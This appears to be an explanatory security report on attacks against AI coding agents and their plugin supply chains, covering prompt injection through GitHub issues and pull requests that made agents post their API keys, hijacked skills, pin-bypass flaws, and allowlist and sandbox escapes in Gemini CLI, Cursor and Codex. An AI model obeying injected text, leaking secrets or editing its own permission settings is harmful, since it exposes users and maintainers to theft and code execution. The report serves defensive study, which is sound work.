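Remotely hosted tool servers are harder to pin because the user doesn't install a package. The platform stores an address, and the server's operator can replace the program behind that address at any time. The tool descriptions can also change each time the platform connects. No new version number appears on the user's machine, and the user has no earlier file hash to compare against.

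A platform could narrow this gap by saving a hash of the descriptions when the user approves them and asking again if they change. That would catch a server that later added hidden instructions to a description, as in the tool poisoning experiments. It would not catch a server that changed its behaviour but kept the same description. For example, a remote email service could start copying messages to an outsider, as postmark-mcp did. The operator could also give different users different answers, so one user's inspection would be of little use to others. In practice, users' safety depends on the honesty and security of the remote server's operator, and on how much their agents can send to the server.

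A locally installed component has the same weakness if it fetches instructions from elsewhere. AIR, a company that sells security products for AI agents, demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace repository and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained a link to further instructions. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and AIR later changed what was behind the link. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents and collected only the user's email address.

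*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces this test on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill, the review and the file itself. The number of agents, however, is AIR's own count. In Hoppe's account, the checks failed because reviewers and scanners examined the skill before AIR changed the instructions that agents would fetch. Pinning the skill would not have prevented this, because its own file could stay the same while the linked instructions changed.

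### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell is AIR's name for a flaw in how four coding agents installed pinned plugins. The company published it on 17 September 2026 and named Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI as affected. The flaw affected even people who had followed the usual advice to pin their plugins.

Marketplace entries for plugins often point to a Git repository. An entry can name a branch, which is a movable label that normally points to the newest commit, or it can pin the plugin to one commit by its 40-character hash. Pinning lets the marketplace's reviewers check one snapshot while the plugin's author keeps working without changing what users install. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation for Copilot described pinned installs as immune to moved branches and rewritten history.

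Pinning is optional for marketplaces. In August, Red Hat (2026) warned that Claude Code plugin updates had no version pinning or content hash, and that anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was then on the default branch. Plugin4Shell concerned pinned catalogue entries, but Red Hat's warning fits unpinned ones, where a single malicious commit is enough for an attack.

The four agents requested the pinned commit but did not check which commit they received. As Constantin explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Git allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit hash, and it uses the branch when a name could mean either. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use such a branch to supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the plugin at the pinned commit. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot had this version of the flaw. Gemini CLI fetched the right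 commit, but a different ambiguous name could make it install other code in the next step.

The marketplace recorded the right hash, and comparing it with the installed code would have exposed the substitution, since the attack did not break the hash function. The remedy is therefore a small check. After fetching a plugin, the agent identifies the commit in the folder and stops unless it matches the pin. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. At publication, Copilot had no fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

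Automatic updates made the flaw more serious because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty step. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports AIR's finding that when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the substituted code could reach existing users of the plugin. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because those users didn't have to do anything.

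The term is accurate for the victim, but the attack has preconditions. The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, whether as its author, through a stolen account or after a transfer of ownership. To reach existing users through an update, the attacker also needs the marketplace to change its pin. The repository's host has to allow the misleading branch name.

GitHub does not allow such names. A commenter in a forum thread on *The Comforting Lie Of SHA Pinning* had described this restriction by March 2026 and said it was GitHub's own rule, not part of Git. AIR says that self-hosted Git servers and Bitbucket, another large code host, do allow them. GitHub cited its restriction in response to the report, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, and AIR replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

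Both positions are correct, but they lead to very different estimates of the danger. If nearly all pinned plugins are on GitHub, the main version of the flaw exposed few people. Help Net Security's account does not give the share hosted elsewhere, so it does not support the claim that every user of the four agents was exposed. GitHub's ban on hash-like names may not cover Gemini CLI, which confused a different kind of name. Either way, the agent should do the check, because a marketplace cannot control what Git does on the user's computer.

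Turning off plugin updates would have reduced exposure to Plugin4Shell, but it also blocks security fixes. Someone who had pinned an old version of mcp-remote, for example, would have kept its critical flaw. The Plugin4Shell fix itself came through an update to the agent platform. A reasonable compromise is to update the platform promptly and to change the pins on third-party plugins only after reviewing the changes. This takes work, and a small team with dozens of plugins may decide that automatic updates from a careful marketplace are safer than pins that nobody maintains.

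### Takeovers and the claim to be first

The risk from Plugin4Shell depends partly on how often attackers gain control of a trusted plugin's repository. As evidence that this happens, AIR points to its separate research, which it calls SkillJacking. Help Net Security reports that AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents.

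These figures are AIR's own count, and Help Net Security doesn't give the method behind them, so it is unclear what AIR counted as a hijack, how it identified the agents, and whether outsiders had taken over all 925 skills or AIR had only shown that someone could. A change of owner also doesn't prove malice, so the figure is not comparable with the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed by running them. If the totals are right, the average hijacked skill reached about 145 agents, which suggests that most of the skills were little used, or that a few were popular and the rest reached very few agents. AIR also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its announcement said that customers of its marketplace and filter were not affected by Plugin4Shell.

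AIR argues that its three pieces of research prove the whole attack "end to end", but they support its parts separately. The brand-landingpage test showed that an outsider could publish a skill and later change its effect through a link, without needing to defeat a pin. SkillJacking concerned ownership. For Plugin4Shell, AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents. An attacker could plausibly combine these steps, but Help Net Security's account does not describe a real attack that did so.

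AIR also calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". Taken broadly, the claim is wrong, because attacks through agent components were already well known. Postmark-mcp began copying emails in September 2025. In February 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) described Koi's audit of 2,857 skills as exposing new supply-chain risks. Pillar Security also reported that an attacker took over an open-source project and published a malicious VS Code extension (CVE-2026-28353). The extension contained code meant to use the developer's own coding agents to collect sensitive information.

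AIR could reasonably distinguish these cases from Plugin4Shell, because they were malicious components and Plugin4Shell is a vulnerability in legitimate software. But so was the flaw in mcp-remote, which JFrog disclosed more than a year before AIR's announcement. AIR's claim is easier to defend if it means that Plugin4Shell is the first published flaw in how several major agents enforce a plugin pin. None of the earlier cases was of that type, but this still makes Plugin4Shell a new member of a known class rather than the first of a new one.

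### Approval that outlived the approved component

A platform can install the right version and still apply a decision the user made about a different one. CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, is an example. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and keeps the user's real credentials outside them. When an agent contacts a service such as Anthropic or GitHub, a proxy program on the user's computer handles the login, so the agent can use a credential without holding a copy of it.

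Users can add third-party configurations called agent kits and authorise the network destinations that a kit may contact. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found weaknesses in how Docker enforced those authorisations. If a kit changed after the user had approved it, the proxy could send a credential to a destination the user had never authorised, without prompting the user again. This could happen without the agent leaving its virtual machine.

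The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. It affected integrations for 13 services that shared credential-handling code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth access tokens.

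Pinning the kit would have blocked the unexpected change, but it would not have fixed the flaw in the approval. The user had agreed to certain destinations for one version of the kit, and the platform in effect applied that agreement to every later version. An approval is safer if the platform stores it with a hash of the approved component, or at least with the permissions the user saw, and voids it when the hash or permissions change.

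An earlier flaw in the same product had a similar cause, a rule that was applied only once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Docker Sandboxes blocked a type of network message called ICMP only when it first created a network. After a restart, it rebuilt the network without the block. This happened without any change to a third-party component.

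If a platform asked users for approval again after every update, they might get so many requests that they stop reading them. Phone operating systems commonly ask only when an app needs a new permission, and an agent platform could do the same when a component gains a new tool, script or destination. But postmark-mcp needed no new permission to copy messages, so a rule based on permissions would have missed it, and probably only a review of the changed code would have found it.

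### What registries and platforms verify

Registries mostly offer some assurance of the publisher's identity, and it is often weak. When Koi audited ClawHub, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill there. The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, is stricter and requires publishers to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. This makes it harder to publish under someone else's name, but not under a similar one.

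Attackers can use similar names to impersonate known developers. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Island traced to roughly 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or tool servers. Public registries carried more than 600 listings for repositories in the campaign. One publisher used an account name one character different from a known developer's and copied that developer's profile. Checking that the publisher controls the account would not catch this impersonation, because the attacker does control it.

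For ordinary packages, the main registries also offer evidence of integrity and provenance. npm signs the packages it distributes, so users can confirm that a download matches npm's copy. npm has let publishers attach build attestations since 2023, and PyPI has accepted attestations since 2024. Tool servers distributed through these registries can use these features. But attestations are optional, and they do not show that the source code is safe. If an attacker with access to the repository commits malicious code, the build service can still issue an accurate attestation that the package was built from that code.

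A signature is most useful when the signing key is kept separate from the code host. In May 2025, researchers from Hacktron, a company that sells AI-based security testing, reported a flaw in GNU Savannah, which hosts the source code of the command shell Bash. The flaw let them log in as Bash's maintainer, Chet Ramey, though they did not change the code. iTnews' *Flaw in GNU's code forge could have let attackers backdoor Bash* notes that users receive Bash in release files that Ramey signs himself, so a planted change would probably have had to get past him first. A plugin that an agent installs directly from its repository lacks this second check, unless the author signs commits and the platform verifies the signatures.

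Signatures also depend on the organisations that vouch for keys. In October 2026, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues digital certificates, had generated eight private keys, two of them for code signing, so badly that anyone could work them out from public information. One of the secret values was the number 4. The keys had been recoverable since April 2025. Chrome's developers blocked the certificates within two hours of the report, but Hackaday expects the problem to last much longer in software other than browsers.

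These systems work less well for skills and remote servers than for packages. Most skills are plain text with no build step, so a build attestation would add little to a signed commit. The operator of a remote tool server could publish its source code and an attestation for the built program, but users who connect to the server normally couldn't confirm that it is running that program.

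## Agents that run in build pipelines

A build attestation shows that a particular build service produced a package, so its value depends on what happens inside that service. Some projects now run agents there. A continuous integration (CI) system automatically builds and tests each proposed change to a program, and in many projects it also publishes new releases. Engineers call the whole sequence a build pipeline, or CI/CD (CD is short for continuous delivery).

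GitHub's built-in pipeline service is GitHub Actions. Maintainers write workflows, which are files that list the jobs to run and the events that start them, and GitHub runs each job on a temporary machine. Anthropic and Google offer ready-made components that run their agents in these jobs. Projects use agents to sort incoming bug reports (known as triage), review proposed code for security mistakes, or attempt a fix.

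### Three conditions for serious harm

A developer who runs an agent interactively types the request and can often refuse a risky step. In a pipeline, a stranger's message may start the agent, and nobody is there to answer a permission prompt. On most public GitHub projects, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). The pipeline may also hold the token that publishes the project's packages. An attacker who obtains that token can publish malicious code to everyone who installs the next release.

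The worst outcomes require three conditions to hold together:

1. The agent reads text that an outsider can write.
2. The job can reach secrets, such as access tokens or publishing keys.
3. The job can send data out or change code.

Removing any one of them limits the damage:

| What the maintainers remove | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders' text | Attack through a trusted contributor's account or a compromised dependency |
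| Secrets, including tokens that can change the repository | Waste computing time, or mislead the agent into a wrong label, review or suggestion |
| Any way to send data out or change code | Make the agent's findings wrong, without receiving the secrets it has read |

None of the three is easy to remove completely, because a triage agent is meant to read what strangers write, needs a credential to use its model, and has to put its answer somewhere.

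Some projects restrict who can start the job to keep outsiders' text away from the agent, but these filters have failed. GMO Flatt Security, a security company, found that one mode of Anthropic's GitHub component did not check whether the account that started it belonged to a human, so an outsider could get past the restriction and feed the agent untrusted text. The company used the triage workflow in Claude Code's repository as its example. *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (AWS, 2026) describes a case without an agent, in which filters were supposed to let only trusted accounts start builds for four of AWS's open-source repositories. The filters' patterns were too loose, and someone who obtained a suitable account number could have gained administrative permissions.

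Even a perfect filter would check only the person who starts the job. If a maintainer assigns an agent to an issue that a stranger wrote, the agent still reads the stranger's text.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack method he called "Comment and Control", which he developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he confirmed it on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

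Guan's method needed only GitHub, whereas attackers usually need their own server to receive stolen data. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* explains that the malicious instructions were in ordinary pull request titles, issue texts and comments, and that the stolen API keys and tokens could come back in a comment or a commit.

Claude Code Security Review received the untrusted text in the title of a pull request. The agent then published its own Anthropic API key as a comment, according to the news account reposted in diyhaven858's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. The Gemini CLI Action received the untrusted text in an issue and the comments below it. That agent posted its Gemini API key publicly, according to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster. Google paid a $1,337 bounty for the Gemini report.

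Copilot Agent works on issues assigned to it and submits its code as a pull request. GitHub had given it three protections that did not depend on the model: a filter that removed secrets from the program's environment, a scan for secrets in the output, and a firewall that limited network access. Guan reports that he bypassed all three. A firewall can do little to stop this kind of theft, because the agent needs access to GitHub to do its work and the attacker collects the stolen data there.

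These were demonstrations by researchers, and the accounts do not give success rates. Even a low rate would leave a public project at risk, because an attacker can open another issue and try again.

In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's more general Claude Code GitHub Action, which Guan did not test, could also expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content.

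### Flaws in the vendors' own pipelines

Elad Meged of the security company Novee Security presented related work at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole pipeline secrets from the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the agents' default configurations. Each agent trusted something an outsider could influence, though what it trusted differed from agent to agent.

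Claude Code has a tool for fetching web pages, and Anthropic had approved certain sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the approval covered the whole site, including pages that an attacker controlled. Requests to those pages needed no permission and were not subject to the user's own restrictions on the agent's tools.

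Fetching pages from Hugging Face could leak data because the site counts downloads. An attacker who had already injected instructions could make the agent request files in a pattern that encoded a secret, then read the secret from the counts. Anthropic had in effect trusted the site because its operator was trustworthy, although strangers wrote much of its content.

The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. The public record does not show how the new version treats the site, but the fix had to end the automatic approval of every address on it. Users with automatic updates already had the new version when Anthropic published its advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces. In the advisory, Anthropic thanks Novee for reporting the flaw.

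This CVE is narrower than some coverage of the talk implies. It describes only a way to send data out, but eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists it beside a demonstration in which prompt injection led to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine. The CVE has a medium severity score of 6.0, and the attacker still needs some other way to get text to the agent. eSecurity Planet also says that Anthropic released several patches, so the CVE may cover only part of what Meged showed.

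**Gemini CLI.** Google's advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two faults in how Gemini CLI behaved when it ran without a person present.

One flaw concerned trust in the project folder. In interactive use, a person had to declare a folder trustworthy before Gemini CLI would load settings from it. In a pipeline, the program trusted the folder automatically. If the job was reviewing a stranger's pull request, the stranger could supply settings that ran code on the machine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) adds that this happened before the sandbox started. Because the runtime loaded the settings file itself, even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the attack.

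The other fault was in a mode that approves actions without asking. Maintainers could list the few shell commands they wanted to permit, but in this mode Gemini CLI ignored which commands were listed and allowed any command. An injected instruction could therefore run any shell command, even in a workflow that looked restricted.

Version 0.39.1 requires explicit trust in the folder and enforces the list of commands. Both changes can break existing workflows, some of which relied on the automatic trust. Maintainers can restore trust in the folder with one setting. Google recommends this for workflows that handle only trusted input, such as pull requests from known collaborators, and tells maintainers to harden the workflow first if the input is untrusted.

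Google's GitHub component normally runs the newest Gemini CLI, so most users would have received the fix automatically. Projects that had pinned an older version had to change the pin. The flaw's severity score was 10.0, the maximum. When MITRE published the CVE record in June, two months after Google's advisory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had noted no exploitation. CISA's assessment of the Claude Code flaw that month also noted none.

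Codex reads a project's standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, which was assumed to be written by the maintainers. eSecurity Planet reports that Meged found workflows in which the file was writable, so an injected instruction could be saved there and influence later runs. In response, OpenAI tightened the workflows in its own repositories and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. The tighter workflows protect OpenAI's projects, but other maintainers have to read the warning and check their own workflows.

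### When the compromised package is an agent tool

Attackers have also published unauthorised versions of agent tools and other developer software. In these attacks, an agent may be the attacker's means of entry, the software whose release the attacker alters, or a tool that the malicious release uses on victims' computers.

| Case | Way in | What the attacker published | Part played by an agent |
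| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | A build token with too many permissions | A version meant to delete files and cloud resources | Target and intended instrument |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A pull request title that the pipeline ran as code | Versions that stole credentials | Instrument |
| Cline command-line tool, February 2026 | Probably an agent that sorted issues | A version that also installed OpenClaw | Target and probable way in |

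#### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. The project's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes how an agent in its pipeline could have exposed the token for publishing Cline.

In December 2025 the maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent could run shell commands, so an issue title with hidden instructions could lead to code running in the job.

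The maintainers had limited the triage job's permissions. It could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code and did not have the publishing secrets. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which did have those secrets. A cache stores files from one run so that later runs can reuse them. An attacker in the triage job could replace stored files with malicious ones, which the release job would then load.

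The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until he published it on 9 February. The maintainers then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but they deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous release, but installing the package also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

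Rizwan explains how the token could have leaked but publishes no direct proof that the intruder took it this way. He credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes the explanation likely. He also calls the added software benign and says it posed no security risk. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but users received an agent platform they had not asked for, and the intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

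#### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces a compromise of the extension to a GitHub token in its build configuration that had more permissions than it needed. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

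AWS discovered the excessive permissions while investigating a flaw in CodeBuild, its build service. Code in a pull request that CodeBuild built automatically could extract the repository's access token from the machine's memory (AWS, 2025). The build met all three conditions for serious harm without involving a language model, because it ran the outsider's code directly.

Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* says the code added to the extension was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the code contained a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker's syntax error kept it from running, and AWS says it changed nothing in customers' systems. The release process didn't catch the code,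 and the compromised version was available for six days before anyone discovered the problem.

#### Nx

Nx is a set of build tools for software projects, not an agent. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) reports that on 26 August 2025 attackers stole Nx's npm publishing token and distributed malicious packages for four hours.

The attacker got in through an older kind of injection. A workflow that checked pull requests inserted each pull request's title into a shell command, so a crafted title could run as code. According to The Hacker News (2025), the workflow's trigger gave it a token with write access to the repository. The checking job did not hold the npm token, but the attacker could use that job to start the publishing job, which did. In a statement quoted by Socket, a supply-chain security company, the Nx team called the vulnerable job "just a means to trigger" the publishing job.

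The malicious Nx packages searched victims' computers for credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack* notes that the packages also used AI command-line tools already on those computers to help find sensitive files. An installed agent is useful to malware because it can search for things by description and already runs with the user's access.

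The Nx and Amazon Q attackers did not need an agent to get in, so removing agents from pipelines would not have stopped either attack. Cline's triage workflow had no flaw like the one in Nx's workflow, which put text straight into a shell command. But Cline's workflow gave a model access to a shell, and that was enough to make an issue title a possible way to run code.

### A safer configuration

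Maintainers can greatly reduce the risk by keeping secrets out of any job that an outsider can trigger. GitHub does this by default for many pull requests from forks, which are other people's copies of a repository, according to the account that diyhaven858 reposts. The default did not protect Nx, which had chosen a trigger with greater privileges, or the Gemini CLI Action, which exposed its key through an issue rather than a pull request.

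An agent that uses a hosted model also needs a credential for that model, the kind of secret that Comment and Control revealed. Maintainers can give the job a separate key with a low spending limit, so a leak costs some money but does not affect releases. They can also keep the key in a proxy outside the job, as Docker Sandboxes does for agents on a user's computer.

The job's repository token should be read-only wherever possible. The Amazon Q attacker could not have added code with a read-only token. Cline's triage job already had read-only access to the code, but the shared cache provided a way around that limit.

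Publishing should take place in a separate job that jobs handling strangers' input cannot influence. Cline had a separate release job, but it loaded files that the triage job could alter. Nx had one too, but the job that checked pull requests could start it. A publishing job should therefore use no cache that other jobs can write to, and no job that handles strangers' input should be able to start it.

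Cline and Nx both stopped using stored npm tokens after their incidents. With npm's trusted publishing, the registry accepts a release from a named workflow that authenticates with a short-lived credential, so the pipeline has no long-lived token to steal. npm had introduced trusted publishing less than four weeks before the Nx attack, and Socket reports that Nx moved all its packages to it within a day.

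Trusted publishing does not help if the attacker's code runs inside the trusted workflow, because that code can request a credential too. The resulting package could also carry a valid attestation. Nx therefore also requires a person to approve each release. This delays releases, and it works only if the person reviews the changes.

Cline's failed token replacement suggests that, after a leak, maintainers should also test that the old credential no longer works instead of relying on a management page. Cline now runs this test.

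A triage agent can still be useful under these limits. It can read an issue in a job with no shell and no repository credentials, and return one label from a fixed list. A second job that runs only ordinary code can check that the label is on the list and apply it. The worst effect a malicious issue could then have on the repository is a wrong label. An agent that writes code needs more freedom, so its changes should go through the same review as a stranger's pull request before any job with publishing secrets uses them.

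## Approval prompts and command allowlists

A triage agent can work without a shell, but most coding agents need one, so the platform has to decide which commands to run. A permission policy determines which actions an agent may attempt, and isolation limits what those actions can affect. If an agent tries to delete a folder, the policy determines whether the platform runs the command, asks the user or refuses. If the command runs, a sandbox or other isolation determines which files it can reach.

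A good sandbox can contain the damage from a command that should not have been allowed. But platforms usually run allowlisted commands outside the sandbox, according to *Bad Vibes*, a conference talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman on flaws in coding agents. On those platforms, one wrong entry in the allowlist lets a command run without approval or a sandbox.

### Permission modes

Most platforms offer some version of these modes:

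| Mode | What the platform does with a command | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask every time | Waits for the user to approve or reject it | People stop reading the requests |
| Allow listed commands | Runs it if it is on the allowlist, and otherwise asks | A listed command may do more than the user expects |
| Run everything | Runs it without asking | Only isolation limits the damage |

Many platforms also have a denylist of commands that the agent must never run. According to *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), platforms usually check the denylist first, then the allowlist, and send any command on neither list to the user or, as in Claude Code's auto mode, to a model that acts as judge.

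Asking for approval every time makes it hard to leave an agent working alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away under Claude Code's original default. Many users loosened the rules themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026; 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

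### Why a command's name is a poor guide

A shell is a programming language, so one line can join several commands, insert the output of one into another, or start a program that runs more code. Determining whether a line is safe requires predicting what all of that code will do, and a list of command names doesn't contain enough information for that.

A person reading a prompt has the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

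Chen and Lin measured how often command denylists have gaps. One project's denylist, for example, blocked six common commands for displaying a file of secret settings, but other standard commands could display the same file. To find such gaps, they had a language model propose alternatives to blocked commands, then ran the alternatives in a sandbox to check that they had the same effect. They tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% had gaps, depending on the type of bypass. Completing a list meant to block specific operations would have taken 217 more commands on average.

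The study covers only seven kinds of file operation, and it shows that bypasses exist, not that agents often use them. But even experts' lists had gaps. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code uses a built-in list to find and set aside allow rules that would let arbitrary code skip the classifier. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing tool that can start a shell. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any such list will be incomplete.

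An allowlist is safer than a denylist in one respect, because a command the author forgot triggers an approval prompt instead of running. An allowlist fails when the matching wrongly accepts an unlisted command, or when a listed command does something the author did not expect.

### Gemini CLI: a repair that was not enough

Google has had to fix Gemini CLI's allowlist repeatedly. In July 2025, researchers showed that the program could mistake a line containing a malicious command for a harmless text search and run it without asking for approval (ITPro, *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool*). Google fixed the flaw in version 0.1.14.

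Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, whose talk at Black Hat Asia surveyed many coding agents, found another weakness, in Gemini CLI on Windows. Google designed the program to analyse each line with the parser for PowerShell, a Windows shell, and to check every command in the line against the allowlist. But a bug made the program always start an older shell, for which it checked only the beginning of the line. A forbidden command could therefore run if it came after an allowed one.

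After Google's initial fix, the parser found both commands. But PowerShell can also call functions from .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, and the parser does not class those calls as commands. Because the policy covered only commands, a line could still combine an allowed command with a .NET call that started any program, and Gemini CLI would check only the allowed command. The policy therefore needed a second fix.

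The allowlist fault in pipelines that Google fixed in April 2026 was simpler, because Gemini CLI did not apply the list at all.

### Cursor: a harmless command with a changed effect

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that let an injected instruction change environment variables without the user's knowledge. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start. Git, for example, reads one to choose which program displays its output. The commands that change these variables are built into the shell. Cursor treated them as safe and ran them without asking, even if the user's allowlist was empty.

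Later, the user might approve a request to list the project's branches. The request accurately described a normally harmless command, but Git would now start a program the attacker had chosen. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have revealed this, because it did not show the earlier change. If the user had already allowlisted the command, no prompt appeared. Lisichkin also found variants that needed no approved command.

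According to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the flaw affected Cursor versions before 2.3 in automatic mode with the allowlist switched on. Lutra Security's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) gives its severity as 7.2 out of 10. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its parser cannot classify a command. This prevents hidden changes to the environment, but an allowlisted command's effect still depends on that environment.

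The technique is older than coding agents. Lisichkin notes that the security company Elttam published similar tricks in 2020, but an attacker then needed access to the victim's machine to set the variables. With an agent, text in a README may be enough. Aizen, in *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc*, lists a flaw similar to Cursor's in OpenClaw, where environment settings bypassed the allowlist.

### Codex: a read-only command that could write

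Codex had a built-in list of commands that it ran without approval and outside the sandbox, on the assumption that they were harmless whatever their arguments. One was a Git command for displaying a commit. Fogel (2026) explains in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* that certain options let this command write chosen text to a file. An attacker could use an injected instruction to change the project's Git settings this way, so that the attacker's program would run the next time the user compared two versions of the code. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, calls the flaw GitPwned.

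The first reviewers of Fogel's report could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would have stopped the command.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0, released in February 2026. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects the arguments and settings passed to Git and asks for approval unless the command only reads. This works only if OpenAI knows every Git option that can write a file or start a program. Removing Git from the allowlist, an alternative Fogel suggests, would close the gap but produce many more prompts.

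Fogel concludes that "Commands aren't inherently safe or dangerous; invocations are", where an invocation is a command together with its arguments. The Cursor flaw shows that checking the invocation is not enough either, because the same invocation had a different effect after the environment changed. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), an overview of Pillar's findings, therefore says the policy should also consider the folder, the configuration and the possible side effects.

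### Files that configure the agent

An agent has to edit project files to be useful, and a bad change to source code usually does nothing until someone builds or runs the program. The agent's own settings files need stricter protection because the platform acts on them directly, and an agent that can edit them can give itself new permissions. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman point out that these files can name a tool server and the command that starts it, or list commands that need no approval.

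Settings supplied by a stranger are also dangerous. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI Command Injection Vulnerability* describes how Codex ran commands from configuration files that came with a project. Codex based trust on the file's location rather than its contents, so someone could replace a harmless entry with a malicious one without triggering a new approval prompt.

Platforms try to block edits to these files, but one file can have several valid paths. Windows normally ignores capitalisation in file names, and it can keep a second, shortened name for a file for use by very old software. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, adds another path. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found agents whose checks recognised only the usual spelling. In Claude Code, permission to edit files also covered the commands that move them, and a protected settings folder lost its protection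 if the agent renamed it.

A more reliable check finds the actual file a path leads to before comparing it with the protected files. Cohen and colleagues also recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can cause code to run on the user's computer. Claude Code's auto mode has a default rule against changes to the agent's own permission settings.

### How well people review requests

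A platform that asks for permission relies on the user to read the request. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, and 97% according to its announcement of August 2026. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are for routine commands that anyone would approve. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people think about plans but approve commands without thinking, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

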